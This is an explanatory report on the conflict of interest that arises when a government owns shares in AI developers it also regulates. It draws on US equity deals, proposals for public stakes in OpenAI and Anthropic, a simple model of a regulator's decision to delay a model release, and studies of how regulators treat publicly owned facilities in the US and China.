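# Conflicts of interest when governments own the AI firms they regulate

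## What does it mean for a government to own part of an AI firm it regulates?

A government can own shares in a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) while also writing and enforcing the rules the company must follow. Shares held by a government, or by a fund or other body it controls, are called a public stake. China has put public money into AI firms for more than a decade, partly through state-backed venture funds, and often gets a say in company decisions in return. Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to support domestic AI start-ups and reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI. People in Washington are discussing a bigger idea, a public stake in the frontier AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, described the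 Chinese and British investments as comparisons for that idea in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

The usual objection is that such a stake creates a conflict of interest, because the government's duty as a regulator pulls against its financial interest as an owner. This conflict exists even if officials scrupulously enforce safety rules against a company whose share price affects the budget. Supporters of public stakes answer that owners have votes and information, which a government might use to keep a dangerous technology under control.

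### Four roles for one state

The US government already plays three roles toward the AI developers and is considering a fourth.

A government regulates a company by setting rules and enforcing them. No single US agency does this for AI. The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips, and the White House has intervened model by model. It asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, according to Ziady in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, and the government lifted export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models only after negotiating with the company. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking leading developers to submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests before release. Compliance is voluntary, as Reuters noted in *Trump says his team will ‘look into’ US taking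 stake in AI*. Trump names criminal law as the backstop, calling the Justice Department and the FBI his "guardrail" in remarks quoted by Anews in *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026). Most of this oversight consists of bargaining and requests, and little of it rests on a statute written for AI, so officials have considerable discretion over what to ask for and when to stop asking.

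A government is a customer when it buys a company's products, as the Defense Department and the civilian agencies do with AI systems. It is also a promoter when it wants the industry to grow and beat foreign rivals, a role led by the White House. Trump told TIME (2026) on 28 September, "We're winning against the world by a lot, and I want to keep winning," moments after warning that regulation can put companies out of business.

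The remaining role is owner. No US body owns part of a frontier AI developer, but the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments have all struck deals for stakes in other industries. Commerce has several roles at once. It promotes American chipmaking by subsidizing factories, it negotiated the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel, and it decides whether Intel's competitors Nvidia and AMD may sell AI chips to China. Under a licensing rule of January 2026, the Treasury takes a share of the proceeds from some of those Chinese sales. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* put that share at an estimated 15 to 20%. Although a revenue share is not equity, it means the government earns money when its own licensing office approves one of these sales.

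In *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, CBS News quotes Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes these deals, as saying that the trouble starts when "the referee now has a personal stake in the teams". The comparison is fair but incomplete. Unlike referees, governments were also customers and promoters of the companies they regulate long before anyone proposed buying shares. Ownership therefore adds to a conflict that partly exists already, and how much it adds depends on the rights the shares carry.

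### What a stake gives its holder

An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on the company's profit. The holder receives any dividends the company pays and can sell the share for more than it cost if the company's value has risen. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividend, so a government holding their shares gains only when the price goes up. A share usually carries votes too, which holders use to elect directors and approve large transactions such as mergers. A shareholder who wants a board seat needs enough votes to win one or has to negotiate for it. Every investor in a listed company can read its public filings, but directors see much more, and a large investor can ask for extra information rights by contract.

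Lawyers can take this bundle apart, and governments have used several of the resulting forms.

A **passive stake** gives the government financial returns but no influence over the firm. The government has no board seat, and it either has no votes or promises to vote as the board recommends. A **controlling stake** gives it enough votes to choose the board. More than half the votes is always enough, and a smaller share is often enough if the other shareholders are many and scattered. A company that a government controls in this way is a state-owned enterprise.

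A **golden share** lets a government veto specified decisions, regardless of the size of its economic interest. The US government obtained one in 2025 as a condition of approving the purchase of US Steel by the Japanese company Nippon Steel. The share reportedly gives the government a permanent say over decisions such as moving the company's legal home abroad, cutting planned investment or relocating jobs, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*.

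A **warrant** is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. It carries no votes until the holder uses it, and it is worth using only if the share price rises above the fixed price. The Energy Department took warrants for 5% of Lithium Americas, a mining developer, in exchange for deferring the company's loan payments. Some deals combine different kinds of stake. The Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of convertible preferred stock in MP Materials, a producer of rare-earth magnets, and also took a ten-year warrant. Convertible preferred stock ranks ahead of ordinary shares for payment, and the holder can exchange it for them. Together, the stock and warrant could amount to about 15% of the company. In the same deal, the department set a minimum price for some of MP's output and promised to buy its magnets, so it became the company's investor, promoter and customer.

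These distinctions matter for the conflict of interest because a government's financial interest in a company can be separate from its power over it. A golden share gives a government power over a company but little reason to care about its share price. A passive stake keeps the government's full financial interest, though it is often presented as harmless because ministers cannot interfere in the business. It also gives up the votes and information that supporters of public ownership want to use for safety.

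### The Intel agreement and its legal footing

The most widely cited model is the US government's passive stake in Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to invest $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company. The money came from grants that Washington had already awarded but not yet paid under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories, and a related defence programme. Intel's filing described the holding as passive, with no board representation and no governance or information rights, as Hindustan Times reported in *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. Intel also announced that the government would vote with the board on matters that need shareholder approval, with limited exceptions.

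Intel got more than cash for the stake. The Commerce Department sped up its payments to the company and, as far as the law allowed, treated Intel's obligations under its grant as discharged, apart from some owed to the Defense Department. Intel had fallen behind on its Ohio factory, and the statute lets the government recover money from a company that does not meet its commitments. In Lawfare's reading, the government took equity when it might have insisted on factories, which probably satisfied the letter of the CHIPS Act but strained its spirit. Intel may have made promises that would soften this judgement, but none is public.

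The US government's stake in Intel has done very well as an investment so far. It was worth $36 billion by April 2026, according to figures Reuters cited in *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, and more than $50 billion by May, as Malay Mail (2026) reported. Those gains are on paper, but they have shaped the politics. When Trump talks about taking further stakes, he cites the Intel profit first.

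Whether the law permits such deals is less clear than their number suggests. Before 2025 Washington mostly took shares in emergencies, and usually with a plan to sell. It received warrants in the carmaker Chrysler as part of the 1980 bailout and sold them at a profit in 1983; it bought into banks and General Motors after the crash of 2008, under a programme that Congress had authorised and given an end date. The recent stakes have no comparable mandate. Almost no statute expressly lets an agency demand equity in return for a grant, a contract or a permit. Lawfare infers that the administration relies on broad wording instead:

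- For Intel, the CHIPS Act lets Commerce give "financial assistance" and enter into "other transactions" on terms it finds appropriate. Congress neither authorised equity nor forbade it, and the Senate never adopted a 2022 amendment that would have required it.
- For MP Materials, Title III of the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to support production of critical goods, largely without regard to other legal limits.
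- For US Steel, section 721 of the same act lets a committee that screens foreign takeovers attach any condition that reduces a risk to national security.

Only the Development Finance Corporation, an agency that invests abroad, has clear standing authority to take equity stakes, and those must be minority stakes. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 forbids an agency to acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" unless a law specifically authorizes it, and the executive branch has in the past read the act as a possible bar to equity stakes, especially controlling ones. A court might also invoke the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorize executive actions of great economic importance.

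A court may never rule on a deal in which a company gives the government shares, because the company has little reason to sue, even if it agreed under pressure. Intel made its deal days after Trump called for its chief executive to resign. Competitors, diluted shareholders and companies that lost a licence after refusing a deal could sue, but each would face procedural hurdles.

### Forty-one companies, and no AI developer

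The Cato Institute's running count of these arrangements had reached 41 companies by late 2026. Of those deals, 15 had closed, four had partly closed, and 22 had only been announced, so news reports that the government owns 41 stakes overstate its holdings. Even a closed deal may have given the government only a warrant. The count excludes the Development Finance Corporation's investments. Most of the roughly $10 billion that the government had committed by February had gone into Intel.

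The best-known holdings are in chips, minerals and steel. Congress may soon supply the missing legal authority for some such investments. Section 1051 of the Senate's defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 would give the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital a dedicated account and express power, through 2037, to buy stakes in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. AI developers are not on that list. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, joined a coalition that wants the section removed. He objects that the Pentagon is also a customer, and asks who would get the contract if it owned stock in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. In its report, the Senate committee behind the bill acknowledges a "high possibility for distorting markets or corruption" and asks for clearer ethics rules for the officials involved.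 Section 1053 would make the Pentagon send Congress the unredacted terms of its past investments within 30 days of enactment.

As of early December 2026, no frontier AI developer is known to have transferred shares to the US government, though there have been offers, a bill and many remarks about the idea.

The idea came from inside the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of government stakes in the large AI firms with the administration in early 2025 and suggested that companies donate equity to start a fund, according to an anonymous source quoted by Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary in *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies*. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported early talks about a plan in which OpenAI and the other leading American developers would each give 5% of their equity to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund,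 which invests that state's oil wealth. OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. It was unclear whether any rival supported the plan, and Ziady reports that people close to the talks said it might need an act of Congress.

The timing looks suspicious because OpenAI was discussing a gift of shares to the government in the same weeks that the government was deciding how widely OpenAI could release its next model. But Altman's lobbying began more than a year before that dispute, so the offer is very unlikely to have started as a payment for lenient treatment. A regulator that accepted the shares would still have a conflict of interest.

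Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, proposes a compulsory stake ten times as large. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825), introduced on 18 June 2026, would levy a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations so that the public received half of those. The shares would carry votes and board seats, which a seven-member commission would use to block decisions it judged harmful. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimated that a 5% annual payout would come to more than $1,000 for every American. It also promised that the companies, not the federal government, would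 bear the loss if they lost value. That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. The fund would still bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and household payments would shrink with it. The Congressional Research Service expects that affected companies or their shareholders might challenge the law's constitutionality.

Anthropic has stayed further from the idea of handing over its own equity. The company and the administration both denied discussing a stake, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). Like OpenAI, Anthropic has published a policy framework that supports sharing the gains from AI broadly. One way to do that without shares is to tax the industry and pay the proceeds into public programmes or a fund. The government would then hold no shares in a particular firm, but it would still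 have a financial interest in the industry's profits, because tax receipts rise and fall with them much as dividends do.

Trump has ruled out taking over the developers outright. When asked in the TIME interview why the government had not bought into them as it had into Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." By late November he was musing similarly about Nvidia, which makes most of the chips they rely on. Nvidia has no unpaid CHIPS grants for Washington to convert into shares, and nobody has explained how such a deal would work. The same difficulty applies to OpenAI and Anthropic. Either they give the shares away or the government trades something for them, and much of what they want from the government is regulatory permission.

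Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and take control in January 2027 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Sanders's bill lapses with the old Congress unless it passes first. He would then need to reintroduce it and win over a president with a veto. At the start of December, Congress was still negotiating the final defence bill, including section 1051. Closer scrutiny is more likely than new law. Some Democrats had already asked for documents on MP Materials, Lithium Americas and Trilogy Metals, complaining, as CBS News described it, that nothing stops a government shareholding from influencing permits and other regulatory decisions.

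## How could owning shares change a regulator's decisions?

When a regulator holds back a new AI model, the developer's owners may lose money. If the government is one of those owners, the loss may make it less willing to hold back the next model. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, quotes Senator Angus King of Maine, an independent, calling this a "built-in conflict of interest". King asked whether a government would pass a rule that might cut the profits of a company it partly owned.

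Critics from different political traditions worry that a government might regulate a company less strictly if it owned shares in it. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, warned that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that would lower the valuation of a company the government has backed. Nat Purser works on AI at the advocacy group Public Knowledge and once did research for the Congressional Progressive Caucus. *The Shareholder's Brake*, in the newsletter scenarica, paraphrases her as warning that a government might enforce safety rules less willingly if enforcement cut the value of its own investment. These warnings are predictions, with no case yet of a shareholding softening a US regulator of frontier AI, because no such shareholding exists.

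A loss on the government's shares falls on the Treasury or a public fund, while the regulator's own salary and powers stay the same. The stake can therefore change a decision only if someone makes that loss matter to the person deciding, a step that people who predict this influence often leave out.

### How the loss could reach the regulator

The most obvious route is through the budget. Shares could influence a regulator this way if the officials who plan spending count on money from the stake, and if they or their political superiors have influence over the regulator. A fall in the share price does not by itself take cash out of the Treasury. If the company pays no dividend, its shares could fall for years without forcing the government to cut any programme. A fall has a much more direct effect when the shares are held in a fund whose payments depend on its value. If the fund that Senator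 Sanders proposes lost a tenth of its value and kept its 5% payout rate, each American would receive about $100 less a year, and members of Congress would hear complaints.

A president or minister can feel pressure even when the budget is unaffected. For this to influence regulation, voters, reporters or opponents have to treat the share price as a measure of the politician's competence, and the politician has to be able to pressure the regulator. Trump already invites people to judge him this way. He told reporters that he "should be a stockbroker" because of the Intel deal, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* reports that by July 2026 he was boasting that the Intel stake was worth more than $60 billion.

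Politicians can expect blame if government-owned shares lose value, and it may outweigh the credit they take for gains. Mukunda, in *Sam Altman offers a Trojan Horse to American taxpayers*, recalls that Republicans attacked the Obama administration in the 2012 election over a failed loan guarantee to Solyndra, a maker of solar cells. The same Energy Department office had also backed Tesla, but only the failure mattered politically. Mukunda expects a permanent stake in OpenAI to put US politicians under pressure every two years, before each major election. The Hindustan Times editorial *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman* predicts that a government unwilling to take a loss might keep a failing developer in business. It also suggests that OpenAI could get faster approval for its models.

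The managers of a public fund could also lobby the regulator. In scenarica's example, a safety agency proposes delaying a model for six months, and someone from the fund attends the meeting to point out how much the delay will cost the public's investment. This person needs access to the regulator and a mandate to earn returns, but no votes in the company, so making the stake passive would not prevent this kind of lobbying.

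A fund manager need not be corrupt to lobby against a delay. scenarica describes such lobbying as part of the manager's fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in the interest of the people whose money one manages. Whether the duty includes lobbying depends on how the legislature writes it. The legislature could forbid the fund's staff to contact regulators about pending decisions, or give the fund aims besides profit. The commission in Sanders's bill would exist partly to block harmful corporate decisions, so its members could hardly claim that returns were their only concern.

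A regulator may also go easy on a company because she expects a minister to overrule or punish her if she doesn't. The minister must have some power over her, such as the power to reverse her decisions, cut her budget or dismiss her, and she must believe he would use it to protect the government's stake. She then drops the case before it reaches him, without being ordered to. Because the minister never intervenes, outsiders can't easily prove that this has happened or rule it out.

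AI oversight in the United States may not need this step. The request to limit GPT-5.6 came from the White House itself, so the regulators already work for the president who would take credit for the stake. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* also says the government would have a vested interest when it weighed whether to limit one of OpenAI's models. The Intel deal suggests that shares can improve a president's view of a company. Engadget reported that Trump stopped calling for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, after the government took its stake. But he may have been using the threat to get the shares, in which case the episode is better evidence about bargaining than about how a government treats a company it partly owns.

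Owning shares also reduces what a government gains by fining a company, because it collects the whole fine as regulator but loses part of it as shareholder. If it owns 5% of the company, a $100 million fine lowers the value of its shares by about $5 million, leaving the public about $95 million better off. If it owns half, the public gains about $50 million. If it owns the whole company, as a city may own its waterworks, the fine only moves money from one public account to another. This weakens enforcement only if the officials who set fines consider the government's finances as a whole, or if the company's managers stop fearing fines because taxpayers will cover them. Neither seems likely with a 5% stake.

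Other kinds of enforcement could cost a government shareholder more than fines. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, fears that a state with shares in an AI company would be less willing to investigate it, hold it liable for harmful products or challenge anti-competitive conduct. When a court orders a company to compensate injured customers, the government's shares lose value and the Treasury collects no fine to offset the loss. A forced break-up could move the share price far more than any fine.

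Finally, if the public owned shares in a company, the company's critics could also threaten public wealth. A researcher who publishes a dangerous flaw in one of OpenAI's models now threatens the wealth of its investors. With a public stake, she would also threaten a fund that belongs to every household, and the company's defenders could tell people so. This would only sway households that knew about the stake and cared about it. Trump hopes that they will, and the Hindustan Times editorial quotes him as saying that if Americans benefit from AI's success, "they're going to like it better". But the sums may be too small for people to care. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $125 per American, and a fund that paid out 5% a year would send each person about $6. Stakes in other developers would add to this, but households would have a large interest in the companies' success only under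 something closer to Sanders's plan.

### A small model of the decision

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to delay an AI model's release. The delay would cost the developer's owners L and avoid an expected harm of B, which is the cost of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. A neutral regulator counts everyone's gains and losses equally, so it delays the release if B is greater than L.

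Now suppose the state owns a fraction a of the company. Its part of the loss is aL, which the neutral regulator has already counted once as part of L. A regulator under pressure counts it again with an extra weight w. The cost of delay becomes L + waL, so the regulator delays only if

B > L(1 + wa).

The weight w stands for all the pressures described above. When w is 0, ownership makes no difference. When w is 1, the regulator counts a dollar of public money twice, and when w is 10, eleven times. A small positive weight doesn't necessarily indicate bias, because raising a dollar in tax usually costs the economy slightly more than a dollar. A weight of 10 is hard to justify on economic grounds, but it could describe a government that badly wants to avoid an embarrassing loss before an election. Both values are illustrations, not estimates.

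A legislature could instead tell a safety agency to ignore shareholders' losses. The agency would then delay a release whenever doing so avoided any expected harm, so its threshold would start at zero. If it nevertheless gave some weight to losses on the public stake, the threshold would rise to waL.

OpenAI's proposal supplies numbers for the example. If a delay cuts the company's $852 billion valuation by 10%, its owners lose $85.2 billion in total, and a public fund with a 5% stake, worth $42.6 billion, loses $4.26 billion. (For the same case, scenarica puts the fund's loss at "more than two billion", about half the correct figure.) The table shows how much expected harm each regulator would need to see before ordering the delay.

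| Public stake | Extra weight on public money | Threshold if the regulator counts owners' losses | Threshold if it should ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | $85.2 billion (L) | Zero |
| 5% | 1 | $89.5 billion (1.05L) | $4.26 billion (0.05L) |
| 5% | 10 | $127.8 billion (1.5L) | $42.6 billion (0.5L) |
| 50% | 1 | $127.8 billion (1.5L) | $42.6 billion (0.5L) |
| 50% | 10 | $511.2 billion (6L) | $426 billion (5L) |

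With a 5% stake and a weight of 1, the first regulator's threshold rises by only 5%. Nobody can estimate an AI model's expected harm that precisely, so this regulator would nearly always make the same decision as a neutral one. But the effect depends on the stake multiplied by the weight, so a 5% stake with a weight of 10 has the same effect as a 50% stake with a weight of 1. A cap on the stake therefore offers little protection if politicians care intensely about its value.

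Ownership raises both regulators' thresholds by the same dollar amount, waL, but it changes the second regulator's job more. The first regulator already weighed harm against money and now requires somewhat more harm before it acts, while the second was supposed to ignore shareholders' money and now counts some of it.

A biased regulator would rarely state w in a memo. Estimates of harm from a new model cover a wide range, and an official who would rather not delay it can choose a figure near the low end. Each such choice may be defensible. scenarica expects professional regulators to resist the pressure in any one case but gradually become more lenient over a hundred cases and a decade of budgets. This is plausible, and it implies an investigator would have to examine many decisions together to find the bias.

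### Doesn't the state already share in the profits through tax?

Supporters of public stakes can reasonably reply that the US government already has a financial interest in every profitable company, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%, yet few people conclude that it cannot regulate companies.

If the government taxes profit at rate t and owns a fraction a of the firm, its total claim on each dollar of pre-tax profit is t + a(1 − t), because its shares entitle it to part of what remains after tax. At a 21% tax rate, it collects $21 of every $100 of profit. A 5% stake entitles it to another $3.95 of the remaining $79, which increases its claim by less than a fifth, to about 25% of profit. A 50% stake adds $39.50 instead, which nearly triples the claim, to about 60%.

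Including tax in the model also reduces the effect of a small stake. If L now means lost pre-tax profit, and the regulator gives all public revenue an extra weight of 10, then tax alone raises the threshold to 3.1L. A 5% stake raises it further to about 3.5L, and a 50% stake to about 7L. The 5% stake therefore adds 13% to the threshold, compared with 50% when the model ignored tax. This makes a warning about a 5% stake much weaker if officials value a dollar of tax and a dollar of shares equally. One could reply that tax itself is a problem, as it may be for governments that rely on tobacco duties or lottery income, but that objection would also apply to taxing AI companies.

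Several critics of public stakes want to tax the companies instead. Big Technology's *The United States’ OpenAI Equity Stake, Meta The Neocloud, Karp’s Attack* argues for sharing OpenAI's success through taxes because a shareholding would make the government both an approver of the company's models and an investor in the company. Axios reported that the AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston wrote "JUST. TAX. THEM." scenarica claims that taxing a company makes a state want it to earn, while owning it makes the state want it to grow. This overstates the difference, since a growing company usually pays more tax eventually. There are some differences in how officials experience tax revenue and returns on shares, and the case for preferring tax has to rest on those.

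Owning shares could change a regulator's decisions partly because everyone can see a share price. Mukunda points out that the government would be regulator, gatekeeper and shareholder at once, but only its role as shareholder could be "assessed every day by anyone with a phone". If a delay lowers OpenAI's future tax payments, the public can't see the loss that same day. This difference will matter more once OpenAI lists its shares on a stock exchange, which Mukunda expected to happen closer to 2027.

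Shares also give the government a financial interest in particular companies. Suppose a regulator delays an OpenAI model and customers switch to Google. The Treasury loses some tax from OpenAI but collects more from Google. If the government owns shares only in OpenAI, however, it has no gain in Google shares to offset the loss on its OpenAI shares. Altman's plan, under which all the leading developers would give up 5%, would offset much of that loss. But Mukunda notes that a government with shares in every large AI firm would have a reason to favour AI over other industries.

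Owning shares also puts different people in charge than taxing companies does. A fund manager who must earn returns has a duty to maximise a company's profits and a reason to attend a meeting about the release of a model, while a tax collector has neither. The legislature can narrow the fund manager's duty, but only after it notices the problem.

Owning shares in OpenAI would also give the government a financial interest in the company before there are profits to tax. OpenAI lost about $21 billion from operations in 2025 on about $13 billion of revenue, according to leaked accounts that, as Mukunda relates, the technology writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. A company that makes losses owes no tax on profits, but OpenAI's shares are still valuable because investors expect profits later. A 5% stake would therefore give the government a $42.6 billion asset to worry about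 in a company from which it probably now collects little or no profit tax. The formula misses this difference in timing because it treats present and future profits alike.

Some taxes carry at least as great a risk of conflicts of interest as owning shares. Axios mentions proposals to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. A token tax would raise money whenever people used a model, even if the developer was losing money. Delaying a popular model would therefore cost the government cash straight away, whereas a fall in the share price would only reduce the value of its shares.

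### What the model leaves out

The figure for L is less certain than it appears in the table. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation comes from a private funding round, not public trading. The effect of a delay on that valuation is even harder to estimate, because investors react to surprises and a delay they already expect may barely move the price. Investors' expectations could also make leniency self-reinforcing. If they come to expect a lenient regulator, they will pay more for the shares, and a strict decision will then cause a bigger fall.

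A company's financial value is a poor measure of its value to society. If a regulator delays an OpenAI model, some of what the owners lose goes to competitors, and a neutral regulator should not count that as a cost to the country. The owners' loss also leaves out what patients, programmers or students lose by not having the model. And if the delay prevents a disaster that would have ruined the company, the owners may gain from it overall. In that case, a patient government shareholder would want the delay as much as the safety agency does.

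scenarica argues that such agreement is normal in other industries and rare in AI. In this account, a government that owns a bank or a carmaker wants it to be healthy both as regulator and as shareholder, while AI safety sometimes requires the government to destroy value in the near term. The contrast is overdrawn. A carmaker's owners lose money when a regulator orders a recall, and bank shareholders lose when a supervisor forbids a dividend. The possible harms from AI may be larger, but the conflict is a familiar one.

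The model covers only one company at a time, which is its biggest limitation. Suppose a regulator could delay an AI model from a rival in which the state owns nothing. The delay would prevent expected harm B, cost the rival L and shift business worth G to a company in which the state owns a share a. A neutral regulator counts G as a gain to somebody and delays if B + G > L. A regulator that gives extra weight w to public money delays if B + G(1 + wa) > L, which is easier to satisfy. If L is $100 million and G is $60 million, the neutral regulator delays only if the expected harm exceeds $40 million. With a 5% stake and a weight of 10, the threshold falls to $10 million.

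A government's stake in one company can make a regulator too lenient toward that company and too strict toward its competitors. Huddleston and DeHaven worry that smaller and newer firms would find it harder to challenge companies with government backing, and the American Action Forum warns in *AI Brought to You by the Feds* that a government shareholder would have reason to protect incumbents. Equal stakes in all the leading developers would give the government less reason to favour one of them over the others. But if a start-up had a safer design, its regulator would still answer to a government that partly owned its competitors.

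## Do regulators go easier on facilities and firms that governments own?

Cities, states and federal agencies in the United States own power plants, hospitals and waterworks that must meet the same environmental rules as private ones. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared public and private facilities under two federal laws and found that public facilities broke the laws more often and that regulators penalised them less. The finding about violations is fairly well supported, but the one about penalties, which matters more for a government that regulates its own companies, rests mostly on one result.

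### Why fines work less well on public bodies

Konisky and Teodoro theorize that managers obey a rule when they expect breaking it to be worse for them than obeying it. In their theory, public managers find rules harder to obey and have less to fear from breaking them. A private utility can usually pass the price of a new filter on to its customers, while the head of a city waterworks has to persuade politicians to raise water rates or borrow. If she breaks the rule, no competitor will take her customers, and no regulator will close the only waterworks in town. Konisky and Teodoro note that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business. The residents whom the rule protects would also end up paying any fine against the waterworks.

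The regulator likewise punishes a violation when it would lose more by tolerating it than by punishing it, and punishing a public body is politically harder because the body has allies in government. For example, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, resisted environmental law when it built the Tellico Dam. It lost a series of rulings and court decisions, then obtained an exemption from Congress. A regulator may also depend on the services of the agency it oversees, or think of its managers as fellow public servants.

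In this theory, the regulator can be lenient without caring about the facility's profits, whereas in the model above, officials are lenient because they give extra weight to losses on public shares.

### What the records of violations and penalties contain

Konisky and Teodoro studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals regulated under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 346 of the plants and 186 of the hospitals. They also studied 4,277 water utilities regulated under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Each utility served at least 10,000 people, and governments owned 3,797 of them.

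They then tried to compare similar facilities by adjusting for a facility's size or emissions, its earlier violations and penalties, the state, the year, and the income, poverty, unemployment and racial make-up of the surrounding county. The water estimates also adjust for whether a utility draws on groundwater, buys its water from a wholesaler or is relatively new.

| Law | Outcome | Public compared with private | Statistically significant? |
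|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | Out of compliance at some point in the year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Clean Air Act | High-priority violator | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Clean Air Act | Any punitive measure after a violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Clean Air Act | Fine after a violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Safe Drinking Water Act | Health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Safe Drinking Water Act | Monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
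| Safe Drinking Water Act | Formal enforcement after a violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

A high-priority violator is a facility that fails to meet core obligations, often persistently. Only about 5% of the plants and hospitals were high-priority violators in a given year, so a 20% increase means roughly one more violator per hundred facilities. The water percentages may understate the gap, because Konisky and Teodoro divided the difference for a typical Colorado utility by the average for the whole sample. Their coefficients imply that a public utility commits about 62% more health violations and 73% more monitoring violations than a private one with the same characteristics.

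The penalty results are weaker. After a violation, public plants and hospitals were about as likely as private ones to receive some sanction, but that sanction was less likely to include a fine. For water, a gap in formal enforcement at least as large as the one found would appear 18% of the time if ownership made no difference. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the gap still counts because their data cover almost every large utility in the country, but this isn't convincing because chance still affects which violations draw a formal response in a particular year. The air results on compliance are also weaker when the comparison includes all types of federally reportable facility. Public ones still violated more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

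Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, and state agencies did much of the day-to-day enforcement. A state regulator who fines a city waterworks doesn't reduce the value of anything the state owns. The study therefore measures how regulators treat facilities owned by other governments, and provides little evidence about regulators whose own government would lose money.

### Other explanations, and later studies

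Public plants might break more rules because they have older equipment or less money. Konisky and Teodoro had data on poverty in each facility's county but not on the facility's own finances, and their only measure of age was a rough indicator for water systems. Regulators might also fine public bodies less because the law limits the fine, or because their violations are milder than others in the same broad category.

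Official records may also make private water systems look safer than they are. Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020), in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, counted violations at more than 317,000 water systems between 1988 and 2017, including small ones at petrol stations and restaurants. Public systems again had more health-related violations, but they had fewer monitoring and reporting violations, the opposite of Konisky and Teodoro's result. The pattern held when they compared only systems that serve communities. Fu and colleagues suspect that some private operators skip tests to avoid discovering an expensive problem, since a missed test usually brings a milder response than contaminated water.

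Ownership may matter less than outside scrutiny. *Not a Drop to Drink?* (2018), which covered 168,823 water systems, found that compliance improved more with size among private systems than among public ones. It attributes this to the greater pressure that large private utilities attract from campaigners.

Following the same waterworks through a change of owner helps deal with differences in equipment and location. *Privatization and Quality* (Sorensen Montoya, 2024) compared municipal systems that private companies bought in four states with similar systems that stayed public. After a sale, violations fell by about 1.4, a large drop relative to the sample average of 1.17, and an index of regulated contaminants fell by 20%. This is better evidence that ownership affects water quality, although buyers often bring new money and expertise too. Private systems also tended to charge more.

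All these water studies use a federal database whose ownership records the EPA does not verify or correct, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Private Water Utilities*. Random errors in those records would make the gap look smaller than it is, while systematic errors could distort it in either direction. The later studies also mainly measure violations, so they support the claim that public utilities comply less well with health standards but do not show that regulators are more lenient toward them.

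### State-owned polluters in China

Chinese governments often own the companies whose pollution they regulate, so evidence from China comes closer to showing a conflict of interest. Wang, Mamingi and colleagues (2003) studied how local environmental authorities collected pollution charges, which firms could in practice bargain over. State-owned enterprises appeared to have more bargaining power than private firms. Firms in financial trouble also appeared to have more bargaining power, so officials may have been protecting jobs as well as public property.

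Eaton and Kostka (2017) studied China's largest state firms, which the central government manages. They argued that Beijing's protection of these firms, which it favours as national champions, and a weak environmental bureaucracy together let them evade the rules. Eaton and Kostka also saw environmental officials becoming more determined and inventive.

Emissions measure leniency less directly than charges do. In 2006 China set pollution-reduction targets that were stricter in some provinces than in others. Maurel et al., in *New evidence on the soft budget constraint*, found that pollution-intensive cities cut their sulphur dioxide emissions substantially, while cities with many state-owned enterprises did not. They attribute this to the "soft budget constraint", meaning that managers who expect the state to cover their losses have less reason to fear a penalty. Jingjing Wang describes an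 episode that fits this account. In 2013 the environment ministry penalised 19 large companies, including the five main power companies and the oil producer PetroChina, for repeatedly faking data on sulphur removal. Large state-owned firms of this kind could still collect tens of millions of yuan a year in subsidies.

However, *Are State-Owned Enterprises Good Citizens in Environmental Governance?* found lower sulphur dioxide emissions where state firms were more dominant, though only in provinces with few corruption investigations. It is hard to tell from raw counts of punishments whether regulators go easier on state firms. State-owned firms accounted for 6.2% of the 963 shutdowns for environmental violations in one collection of Chinese cases from 2016, but most Chinese firms are private, and a small workshop is much easier to close than a power company.

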